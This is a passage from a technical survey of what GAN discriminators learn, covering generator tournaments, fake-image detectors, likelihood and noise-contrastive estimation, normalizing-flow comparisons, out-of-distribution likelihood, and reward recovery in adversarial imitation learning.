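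Olsson and colleagues consider matches between early generators and later discriminators among the most informative, so later discriminators in this run could still detect fakes from early generators. Nothing in the training required them to keep that ability, yet they retained it better than the simple networks that Thanh-Tung and Tran trained on handwritten digits. This may not be memory in any strong sense, because crude early fakes could share defects with the later fakes that the discriminators were training on.

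Discriminators lost the ability to judge other generators once their own generator had nothing left to learn. In a toy task, the generator learned to reproduce a bell curve in several dimensions by about update 8,000. Discriminators saved from then on could not usefully judge even the much worse generators from earlier in the run. Olsson and colleagues then trained a Chekhov GAN, in which each network trains against ten past versions of its opponent as well as the current one. Its discriminators could still judge old generators after their own generator had become nearly perfect. A replay buffer helps for the same reason.

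A larger tournament pitted 60 discriminators from three GANs against generators from five GANs and one autoregressive model, which draws an image pixel by pixel and is trained to maximize likelihood. The ratings broadly agreed with the Fréchet inception distance (computed here with a network trained on house numbers). They even ranked the autoregressive model sensibly, although its blurry images look quite different from the wobbly ones that GANs tend to make. The two measures disagreed only about one GAN trained with the digit labels, which ranked first among the models by rating but third by distance. Olsson and colleagues thought the ratings matched their own visual impression better.

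This is the best evidence that discriminators learn something about realism that applies to other sources. But it comes from combining the scores of 60 discriminators to rate whole generators, which is much easier than judging a single picture with one discriminator. The generators and discriminators had also all trained on the same small photographs. Each match uses one image at a time, so a generator that made only a few different images could still get a high rating if they were excellent. The real photographs were rated only slightly higher than the best generators.

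Some of the ratings were odd. When Olsson and colleagues distorted real photographs, images with added noise got very low ratings, and moderate noise got lower ratings than heavy noise. Photographs with a few small black rectangles scored lower than photographs almost completely covered by them. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the discriminators were so sensitive to noise because generators produce noisy images early in training. A black image resembles neither the real photographs nor any generator's output, so training had not constrained its score.

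The writer Gwern tried the harder version of the task, ranking individual pictures by a single discriminator's score, and described the results in *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, a tutorial on training that GAN on drawn portraits. The first ranking was strange, which Gwern took as a sign that the discriminator had memorised its training images, until someone pointed out a mistake in the code. Gwern reported that the corrected ranking worked much better but still didn't really match realism. Gwern gave no measurements, so this is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the 25-cluster experiment, where the highest scores went to a few clusters that were no more real than the rest.

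### Features for other classifiers

A discriminator's internal features could be useful even if its final score is not. The 2015 paper that introduced DCGAN used a trained discriminator's intermediate values as input to a new classifier, which got good results on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. Others applied the same approach to satellite images. Mao, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?*, tried to explain why features learned by separating real images from generated ones also help to separate real images from one another, such as cats from dogs.

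A discriminator that gives a cat and a dog the same score may still represent them very differently. Suppose it turns each image into 128 numbers and computes its score as a weighted sum of them. If all real images get the same score, their 128 numbers must agree along the direction of the weights, but they can differ by any amount in the other 127 directions.

The argument shows that informative features are possible, but not that training produces them. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the discriminator permits such differences without encouraging them. They also claim that the score must be the same for all real images throughout successful training, or the generator would collapse. This assumes that both networks reach their optimum at every step, which never happens in practice.

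Mao and colleagues trained a GAN with ten generators, a discriminator that separated real images from generated ones, and a second network that classified each fake by the generator that made it. They then froze the features of both networks and trained a new final layer on each to recognise handwritten digits. Both reached 95.9% accuracy when the networks shared all their feature layers. With no shared layers, accuracy was 93.1% using the discriminator's features and 95.8% using the second network's. On CIFAR-10, the gap grew to 6.6 percentage points as the networks shared fewer layers, although the best result with discriminator features was 55.1%, close to the second network's 55.7%.

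This is a rather poor result for the discriminator, because the network that beat it had trained only on fakes. That network had an advantage, though, as training encouraged the ten generators to make different kinds of image, so telling them apart may have resembled telling digits apart.

Mao and colleagues didn't compare either network with an untrained one, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from training. A linear classifier on the raw pixels gets roughly 92% on these digits and roughly 40% on CIFAR-10. Compared with that baseline, the discriminator had learned very little of use about digits but something more substantial about photographs. The sampling experiments also suggest that discriminators learn useful features. A new last layer was enough to turn the discriminators of BigGAN and of the ImageNet model into working filters, so their features contained information that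 their original scores didn't reflect well.

### Detecting abnormal inputs

In anomaly detection, a developer has only normal examples, such as video of people walking, and wants an alarm when something else appears, such as a bicycle. A discriminator that had learned the target distribution would be ideal for this, but Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) found in *Old is Gold* that ordinary discriminators are unreliable at it.

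Their generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It is trained to reconstruct normal images so well that the discriminator classifies the results as originals. At test time, the generator reconstructs each new image and the discriminator scores the reconstruction. They hope the generator will reconstruct a bicycle badly because it was trained only on pedestrians.

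On a standard set of surveillance videos, detection performance fluctuated sharply between consecutive epochs, so the outcome depended on when the developer stopped training. Stopping too early leaves the generator undertrained. If training goes on too long, the reconstructions look so real that the discriminator has to give opposite labels to nearly identical images. It also never receives examples of the failures it will have to detect.

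Zaheer and colleagues fixed this by changing the discriminator's task after adversarial training had finished. They froze the generator and trained the discriminator for only 75 more updates to separate good reconstructions from bad ones. The good examples were real images and the current generator's reconstructions. The bad examples were blurry reconstructions from an old copy of the generator, saved after its first epoch. They made more bad examples by averaging pairs of these blurry images and passing the results through the current generator, to imitate what it does with an unusual input.

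The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a random abnormal frame gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one. AUC rose from 92.9% to 98.1% and no longer depended much on when the first phase had stopped. It was 95.1% with only the old generator's images as bad examples and 95.9% with only the blends.

In one variant, Zaheer and colleagues trained the discriminator on the blends directly, without passing them through the current generator, and AUC fell to 88.5%, lower than before the repair. At test time, every image the discriminator receives has passed through that generator. The discriminator had probably learned to recognise marks of the blending that real anomalies lack. So even the repaired discriminator detects a particular kind of failure rather than anything unlike the normal data, and it needs training examples that closely imitate that failure.

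### Detecting fakes from other sources

Fake-image detectors are the clearest test of what a network learns from separating real and generated images. They are ordinary classifiers that train to completion against a frozen generator, so they face none of the instability of a GAN. Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, examined a well-known detector that had trained on 360,000 real photographs and 360,000 fakes from a single GAN called ProGAN. They tested it on images from other generators, along with real photographs for comparison:

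| Source of the fakes | Real photographs classified correctly | Fakes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% |

The detector caught most fakes from other GANs but almost none from the newer kinds of generator. Its overall accuracy on the newer kinds was about 50%, the same as guessing, because it labeled nearly everything as real.

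Ojha and colleagues mapped the detector's internal features and found two clusters, one of ProGAN's fakes and another that mixed ProGAN's real training photographs with real photographs from elsewhere and the diffusion fakes. They describe the real class as a "sink" for anything without the marks of a GAN. When they averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images from each source, images from several GANs showed a repeating pattern that was missing from diffusion images and photographs. Finding that pattern is enough to solve the training task, so training did not require the detector to learn what photographs are like.

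This seems to conflict with the tournaments, in which discriminators gave sensible ratings to an unfamiliar kind of generator. Several differences could explain this. The 2018 house-number generators made visible mistakes, so a discriminator could detect their fakes without relying on one GAN's hidden pattern. The tournament also pooled 60 discriminators with different weaknesses. And a GAN's discriminator has to find new defects as its generator fixes the old ones, whereas a detector trained against a frozen generator can rely on the first reliable mark it finds. Comparing the two kinds of classifier on the same fakes would help decide between these explanations.

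Ojha and colleagues used frozen features from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, instead of learning features from the real-or-fake task. They labeled each new image real or fake according to whether the stored image with the closest CLIP features was a real photograph or a ProGAN fake. On the unseen diffusion and autoregressive generators, this raised accuracy by 25.9 percentage points over the earlier detector. Training a single linear layer on the same features raised it by 23.4 points. Features from a network trained on the much smaller ImageNet didn't work. The fakes still came only from ProGAN, so the improvement was due to CLIP's broad pretraining.

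*Leveraging Hierarchical Image-Text Misalignment for Universal Fake Image Detection* (2025) found that standard image classifiers trained to spot fakes still did poorly on unfamiliar generators, and that a detector designed for GAN images struggled with diffusion images. Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector did far better. The paper's own method, which also starts from CLIP and looks for mismatches between an image and its description, raised average precision by only 1.7 points over that detector.

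Better-designed detectors have largely overcome the problem on the usual benchmark. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that a detector trained on fakes from ProGAN alone averaged 97.3% accuracy across many generators, compared with 94.6% for the best earlier method. So fakes from a single generator can be enough to train a detector that works on many others. But the benchmark dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about fakes from the newest generators.

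## Comparison with likelihood-based models

The fake-image detectors did not need to learn what photographs are like, because finding one generator's marks was enough. Likelihood training rules out this shortcut by requiring the model to assign high probability to the real examples themselves. Models trained this way assign far higher probability to real images than GAN generators do, but for years they produced worse images than GANs. The probabilities they compute can also be badly misleading for images unlike their training data.

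### What each objective penalises

Suppose the real examples are numbers in two equally common clusters, centred at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model can produce only a single bell curve, so it can't match this distribution. It could spread a wide curve over both clusters or put a narrow one on the cluster at 10.

| | Wide curve over both clusters | Narrow curve on one cluster |
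|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the real examples | −3.7 | −101.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Samples more than 3 units from both centres | 71% | 0.3% |

Likelihood training favors the wide curve because the narrow one assigns a log-probability of about −200 to examples near −10, which make up half of the data. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so missing any part of the data lowers the likelihood sharply. Putting samples where there is no data lowers it much less, because this only takes some probability away from the real examples.

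Under the original GAN objective, a narrow curve over one cluster does better than a wide curve over both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed about 0.69, however much of the data the generator misses, while an ideal discriminator assigns scores close to 0 to samples from the empty space between the clusters. A cluster that the generator never produces has no direct influence on its update.

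A model that could produce two bell curves would match the target exactly under either objective, so the choice of objective matters only for models too limited to do so. Probably all models of photographs are limited in this way. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, argue that limited models trained by likelihood spread their probability too widely, which can make their samples blurry. Developers of diffusion models usually compensate with guidance, a set of techniques that steer samples towards more probable regions during generation. The GAN objective's weak penalty for missing clusters does not fully explain mode collapse, because GANs also collapsed on the ring of eight clusters, which their generators could cover.

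### A classifier that does learn the density

A classifier trained to tell real examples from fakes can learn the target distribution if the source of the fakes is fixed and its density is known. Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced this technique, noise-contrastive estimation, in 2010, four years before GANs. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise distribution q that can produce every possible example and whose density is easy to compute, such as a broad bell curve.
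2. Build a network p_m that gives each input a positive number, its estimate of the density.
3. Let the classifier's score be D(x) = p_m(x)/(p_m(x) + q(x)).
4. Adjust the weights of p_m so that this classifier separates real examples from noise as well as possible. The noise never changes.

The ideal score is p_data(x)/(p_data(x) + q(x)), where q is the noise distribution, so the classifier can reach it only if the model's distribution p_m equals p_data. In the collection of 40% dogs, 30% cats, 20% horses and 10% owls, suppose the noise source produces each animal with probability 0.25. The ideal scores are then about 0.62, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.29. Multiplying 0.25 by D/(1 − D), where D is the unrounded score, recovers the original percentages. The ratio is defined for every animal because the noise source produces all four.

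The densities that p_m computes should add up to one over all possible examples, but for most networks nobody can calculate that sum. Likelihood training needs it, because otherwise the network could increase the likelihood by raising the density of every example. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that noise-contrastive estimation can learn the sum as one more weight. If p_m were twice as large as it should be everywhere, the classifier would label too much noise as real, and training would correct the error.

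*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) compares noise-contrastive estimation with GANs and likelihood training. All three recover the target distribution given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. But noise-contrastive estimation trains a density model inside the classifier and keeps the source of fake samples fixed, whereas a GAN's model of the data is its generator.

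Noise-contrastive estimation often underfits when the noise is too simple, because telling photographs from static requires little knowledge of photographs. Gutmann and Hyvärinen had suggested fitting a rough model of the data first and using it as the noise. Goodfellow took this to its extreme by copying p_m into the noise source after every training step. The classifier then scores everything 1/2, and the average gradient for the weights of p_m is

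$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\nabla \log p_m(x)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_m}[\nabla \log p_m(x)]$$

The second term is always zero because it measures how the total probability changes when the weights change, and that total stays at one. The first term is half the gradient of ordinary likelihood training, so the two methods make the same updates apart from the step size.

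Throughout this process the classifier can't tell real examples from fakes at all, and V stays at −log 4, yet p_m learns the target. Again, scores of 1/2 everywhere contain no information about the data. The information is in p_m, the density model the classifier uses to compute its scores, and an ordinary GAN discriminator has no such component.

Goodfellow then asked whether some discriminator could make a GAN's generator follow the likelihood gradient. This would require the reward for each generated sample to be the density ratio, e^d, where d is the ideal discriminator's logit. The original GAN objective gives log(1 + e^d) instead. For a sample with a logit of −5, both rewards are about 0.007. At a logit of 5, the likelihood reward is about 148 and the GAN reward is about 5. Likelihood training would therefore push the generator much harder than the GAN objective does towards the kinds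 of example it makes much too rarely.

The ideal discriminator contains the information needed for likelihood training, but the GAN objective makes limited use of it. Goodfellow explains that switching to the reward e^d is impractical because an untrained generator almost never produces anything realistic. The average reward would therefore depend on the few realistic samples and vary greatly from batch to batch.

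### When the noise is too far from the data

Noise-contrastive estimation needs an accurate density ratio between the target and the noise. When the two distributions are far apart, they are easy to separate but their ratio is hard to learn, which is known as the density-chasm problem. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* found that a classifier's estimates usually fail once the average log density ratio over the real examples exceeds about 20, where a typical real example is several hundred million times more probable under the target than under the noise. For images, the average can easily be in the hundreds.

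The paper traced this to the limited number of samples, using two bell curves with the same centre, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had only one adjustable parameter and could represent the correct ratio exactly, which ruled out a poor network or a poor optimizer as the cause. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that the loss gets flatter around the correct ratio as two distributions move apart, so many wrong ratios fit almost as well.

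On this problem, the paper's chain of intermediate distributions gave a better answer with 100 samples than the single classifier gave with 100,000. The paper also tested both approaches on handwritten digits, measuring bits per dimension, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean the model assigns the images a higher probability.

| Noise distribution | Noise alone | One classifier | Chain of classifiers |
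|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve fitted to the digits | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Normalizing flow fitted to the digits | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The single classifier learned almost nothing beyond the noise distribution when the noise was Gaussian. With the flow as noise, the final model was good mainly because the flow was already good. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* describes other remedies, including a different loss with a modified optimizer.

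The best argument for using an adversary is that a GAN's generator moves towards the data as it learns, so the discriminator keeps getting harder comparisons without anyone having to design the noise. The drawback is that the generator's density, p_g, is normally impossible to compute, unlike the density of a fixed noise source.

### The same network trained both ways

Normalizing flows allow a direct comparison because a flow can generate samples, as a GAN does, and also compute the exact probability of any image. In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained one flow architecture on CIFAR-10 in three ways: by maximum likelihood, against a Wasserstein critic, and with a weighted sum of both objectives.

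| Training | Inception score (higher is better) | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 |
| Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 |
| Both | 3.90 | 4.21 |

The adversarially trained flow made the most recognisable pictures, yet it gave real photographs less probability than a model that treats every possible image as equally likely, which produces only static and needs 8 bits per dimension. The flow's likelihood mostly got worse as training continued and its pictures improved. The likelihood was just as poor on the training photographs as on new ones, so the flow hadn't simply memorized its data.

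Likelihood and sample quality don't have to conflict. On handwritten digits, combining the likelihood and adversarial objectives gave slightly better likelihood than likelihood training alone and slightly better samples than adversarial training alone.

Grover and colleagues also tried a model that learns almost nothing. It centres a Gaussian on every training image and generates by picking one of those images at random and adding a little noise. For some widths of the Gaussian, this model beat the adversarially trained flow on both measures. Slightly noisy copies of the training set can therefore score highly on sample quality.

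*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison on small photographs of faces, using flows of three depths. Adversarial training produced more coherent faces at every depth shown. When trained by likelihood, the shallowest flow learned only to make patches that looked right locally. But the adversarially trained flows again gave real faces less probability than a model of pure static would. All 19,867 validation photographs had low probabilities, so a few outliers don't explain the result.

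Danihelka and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the generated distribution. The adversarially trained flow had concentrated nearly all its probability in a region with almost no volume. It gave its own samples a very high density, at −1.12 bits per dimension, compared with 4.35 for the samples of the flow trained by likelihood. The number can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Real faces lay outside this thin region. When the researchers ran real faces backwards through the flow, the first two noise values they recovered had standard deviations of about 4 and 9, whereas the flow's own samples come from noise with a standard deviation of 1.

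An accurate critic should have detected such a large mismatch. Danihelka and colleagues suggest that a more powerful critic might be needed to detect that the generated pixels are too strongly correlated. This critic therefore failed to learn the target distribution and also missed one of its generator's largest errors, presumably because that error is hard to notice in individual pictures.

They also proposed a critic that separates information about the data from information about the generator. They reasoned that the first kind can stay in the critic's weights because the data never change, while the generator changes constantly. Their critic therefore receives an extra batch of current generated samples each time it scores an image, and uses that batch to adjust its scores. An ordinary critic has to store both kinds of information in the same weights, and its objective doesn't require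 it to keep them separate.

Flows are unusual GAN generators because their noise must have as many dimensions as the image. These experiments also used small images and early Wasserstein training methods. The results therefore need to be checked on more commonly used generators.

### Larger and newer generators

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) measured what generators had learned without computing densities. They replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated picture of the same category, trained an image classifier on the generated pictures, and tested it on real photographs. If the generator had captured the distribution, this classifier should be as accurate as one trained on the original photographs.

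| Training pictures (256 by 256 pixels) | Accuracy on real photographs | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 2.5 |
| VQ-VAE-2, trained by likelihood | 54.8% | 38.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, trained adversarially | 42.7% | 11.8 |

BigGAN-deep scored clearly better than the likelihood-based model on the standard quality measure, but a classifier trained on its images was 12 percentage points less accurate on real photographs. In four categories, including balloons and spatulas, that classifier identified no real photographs correctly. A setting that makes BigGAN's images cleaner but less varied raised its inception score above that of real photographs, while the accuracy of a classifier trained on those images fell to 5%.

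The two models differ in architecture as well as in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objectives. On CIFAR-10 the order partly reversed. Pictures from two GANs gave accuracies of 72% and 76%, compared with 64% for PixelCNN, an autoregressive model trained by likelihood. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reported 69.2% on ImageNet using pictures from Imagen, a large diffusion model fine-tuned for the purpose. Imagen had also learned from many images outside ImageNet, which probably helped.

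*Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (Friedman and Weiss, 2024) tested several of the best GANs by searching for the noise vector that would make the generator reproduce a given picture. The search found nearly perfect matches for pictures the generator had made. For training photographs, the error was about ten times larger, and the closest match to a bird was usually a realistic picture of a different bird. A GAN trained only on birds reproduced sports cars about as well as birds, and some house numbers better.

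A generator might miss each particular training photograph and still put most of its probability nearby. To test this, Friedman and Weiss added a little random noise to the generator's output, so that every image had some density, and estimated that density by sampling. On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL needed 7.27 bits per dimension for new photographs. A diffusion model needed 2.99, even though its pictures had a slightly worse Fréchet inception distance. The GAN figures depend on the noise model, which Friedman and Weiss concede may be too simple. But their conclusion is probably right, because the gap is very large and agrees well with the exact calculations on flows.

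They also used the densities to classify photographs, by training a separate GAN on each category and choosing the category whose GAN gave the photograph the highest density. This was less accurate than copying the label of the most similar training photograph. A diffusion model did far better at the same kind of task. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) measured how well one diffusion model fitted a photograph under each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels and chose the label with the best fit, which was correct 77.5% to 79.1% of the time. ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on the same photographs, reached 77.7%.

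All of these tests examine generators, so they bear mainly on the claim that the training process as a whole learns the target. Their results make it hard to accept that GAN training has learned the target's density, even when the generated images are excellent and varied. A sufficiently good discriminator could in principle correct the generator's density, since the two together determine the target, but the corrections would have to be enormous.

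### When likelihood is high for the wrong images

A likelihood-trained model can give unfamiliar kinds of images a higher probability than new images of the kind it was trained on, which it shouldn't do if it has learned the distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers needed 2.39 bits per dimension and new CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46, where fewer bits mean higher probability. That is a difference of about 3,300 bits per image, even though the model wouldn't generate house numbers.

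An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs, and a flow trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. This happened throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have prevented it. However, a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also gave house numbers a higher likelihood.

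One reply is that an image can have a high density and still be unlikely to appear. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. In a bell curve with that many dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, the density is highest at the centre, yet practically every sample lies about 55 units away because there is vastly more space at that distance. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that unfamiliar images can likewise have a high density but belong to regions so small that the model almost never generates them. On this account, the models may have learned the distribution reasonably well, and the mistake is to use density as a measure of familiarity.

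A test based on this idea flags images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes it as measuring the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average for held-out images. Friedman and Weiss applied a version of this test to GANs, comparing sets of images with the generator's samples. The training photographs failed it for every GAN they studied. The GANs also gave higher densities to pictures with large flat areas, and the one trained on birds gave higher densities to house numbers than to birds. Adversarial training therefore doesn't avoid the problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found.

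Another explanation is that likelihood mostly tracks how simple an image is. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) confirmed in five kinds of flow that simpler images get higher likelihoods, and reduced the problem by accounting for complexity separately. Other researchers divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model, so that the preference for simple images cancels out. The result is a density ratio, which is what a discriminator estimates. A comparison with a well-chosen second distribution can therefore be more useful than the density alone for judging whether an image belongs to the target distribution. A GAN discriminator makes such a comparison, but its second distribution is the generator's output, which isn't chosen for this purpose.

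Researchers still disagree about whether likelihood can be made to work for out-of-distribution detection. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute its failures to modeling pixels. When they applied a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained network instead, its likelihoods detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its tests, flows that modeled faces better were not reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and a diffusion model could fail very badly. Ding and colleagues' success may be due largely to the pretrained features, just as CLIP's features were responsible for most of the improvement in fake-image detection.

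### Adversarial fine-tuning of likelihood models

Many developers now combine the two kinds of training, using likelihood or a related objective to cover the data and an adversarial one to improve the samples. Zheng and colleagues found a way to do this without a separate discriminator. They start with two copies of a pretrained model, freeze one as a reference, and use the reference's samples as fakes. The discriminator's score is

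$$D_\theta(x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{ref}(x)}\right)$$

where σ converts a logit to a number between 0 and 1, p_θ is the copy in training and p_ref is the reference. Training this discriminator to separate real images from the reference's samples directly changes p_θ, which is also the generator. Zheng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, the best p_θ is the target distribution. This is essentially noise-contrastive estimation with a very good noise source, and the discriminator learns the target because it is itself a density model.

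Their practical version changes the objective. Log-likelihoods of images can be in the thousands, which would push every score to 0 or 1, so they multiply the logit by a small number β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. The ideal solution then becomes proportional to

$$p_{ref}(x)^{\,1-1/\beta}\; p_{data}(x)^{\,1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, the ideal model overshoots the target distribution. Suppose the reference generates 35% dogs, 30% cats, 20% horses and 15% owls, while the target is 40% dogs, 30% cats, 20% horses and 10% owls. The ideal model then generates about 6.5% owls, which is too few. Smaller values of β overshoot further. Zheng and colleagues therefore train in short rounds and use the best model from each round as the reference for the next.

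Without guidance, the Fréchet inception distance of a strong diffusion model improved from 1.60 to 0.97 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, and that of a larger one from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 by 512. Each round took less than 1% as much training as the original model, although the best results needed dozens of rounds. Continuing the original likelihood-type training on CIFAR-10 brought no improvement.

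At the start of each round the two copies are identical, so by Goodfellow's calculation the first update is roughly a likelihood update. The benefit must come after the copies separate, and overshooting probably explains much of it. Zheng and colleagues compare the effect to guidance, which also sharpens a model by exaggerating its difference from a worse one. Their tests measure picture quality, not the likelihood of real photographs, so they don't show that the fine-tuned model is closer to the target in density. Large changes in Fréchet inception distance can also reflect details that people barely notice. When Ravuri and Vinyals passed real photographs through VQ-VAE-2's compression, they got nearly identical pictures back, yet the distance rose from 2.5 to 8.7.

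Adversarial losses also help make diffusion models faster. A diffusion model usually runs its network dozens of times per picture, and developers train a second model to do the same job in one step. A fast model trained only to match the slow model's output tends to lose detail, so developers often add a discriminator that compares its pictures with real ones. In the comparison that Zheng and colleagues compiled for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, the best of these one-step models scored 1.11. A diffusion model of similar size that ran its network 63 times scored 1.58, and the best pure GAN scored 1.51. ROAD, the 2026 method mentioned at the start, belongs to the same family.

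*Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) extends the method of Zheng and colleagues from images to language models that fill in many words at once instead of writing them in order. Such models lose accuracy when they must finish in a few large steps. As in the image version, the discriminator is the ratio of two models' probabilities, in this case language models, so developers have no separate network to train or discard.

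## Reward functions recovered from adversarial imitation

In imitation learning, the target distribution is an expert's behaviour, and a developer trains a policy to match recordings of it. If a discriminator could learn what the expert was trying to achieve, the developer could keep its score as a reward function and use it to train new policies in environments where the expert's exact movements no longer work.

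### Telling the expert from the policy

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Small mistakes then take the policy into situations the expert never encountered, where it makes bigger mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. Many of its algorithms are slow because they must retrain a policy each time they adjust the reward.

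Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this inner loop by using a discriminator. Their method, GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record each state it reaches, such as a robot's joint positions and speeds, together with the action it takes there.
2. Update the discriminator to separate these pairs of states and actions from the expert's.
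3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

An image generator gets a gradient from its discriminator, but GAIL's policy gets only a reward, because gradients usually can't be traced through the environment. The target distribution is the distribution of states and actions that the expert encounters. Ho and Ermon rely on an earlier result that each such distribution belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matches it has copied the expert.

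On most of the harder simulated robot tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer recordings of the expert than GAIL on one arm-reaching task. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward.

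Once the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator gives 1/2 to every state-action pair they visit. With the common reward −log(1 − D), every action then earns about 0.69. A new policy trained on this reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another, except that longer episodes earn more. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) rejects GAIL's discriminator as a reward function because its ideal score is constant. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) also warns that GAIL's rewards may not correspond to a true reward, although they help a policy match the expert.

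### Putting the policy's density in the discriminator

A policy usually computes the probability of each action in order to choose one, so the discriminator doesn't have to learn these probabilities. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed inserting them into its formula:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(\tau)}}{\frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(\tau)} + q(\tau)}$$

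Here τ is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and q(τ) is its probability under the current policy. The learned cost c is the negative of a reward, and Z is a learned constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This discriminator is ideal when e^(−c(τ))/Z equals the expert's probability of producing τ, whatever the current policy is. This is noise-contrastive estimation with the policy as the source of noise, so the discriminator again contains a density model that can learn the target.

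To interpret this density as a reward, Finn and colleagues assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. In this model, an expert choosing between two trajectories is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the one worth one point more, so the logarithm of a trajectory's probability equals its total reward plus a constant. (This is simplest when the environment has no randomness.) They prove that training this discriminator is equivalent to guided cost learning, an existing method of inverse reinforcement learning. GAIL's discriminator doesn't use the policy's density, so its cost function can't be separated from that density and recovered.

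The paper had no experiments. When Fu and colleagues implemented the method, it failed on all but the simplest of four standard tasks, because a discriminator that scores whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal. They therefore scored single steps:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

In this formula, π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and f is the learned term. Suppose an expert turns left at a junction 80% of the time and right 20%, and the policy reaches the junction as often as the expert does.

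| Policy's chance of turning left | Ideal D, left | Ideal D, right | f, left | f, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

The score D is higher for left than for right against one policy, lower against another, and equal for both once the policy matches the expert. The learned term f is always higher for left, by the same amount.

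With single steps, f depends partly on the policy. If the policy reached the junction half as often as the expert, both values of f would rise by 0.69, but the difference between them would stay the same. This dependence disappears only when the policy visits each state as often as the expert.

The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. When imitation succeeds, this reward is zero for every action, so it is as uninformative as GAIL's. To get a usable reward, the developer has to extract f from the discriminator.

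### Which reward comes out

At the solution, f(s, a) is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a in state s. In the maximum-entropy model, this is also the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than what the expert can usually expect from that state. f therefore describes what the expert does in the training environment, and if a wall later blocks a left turn that the expert took there, f still rewards turning left.

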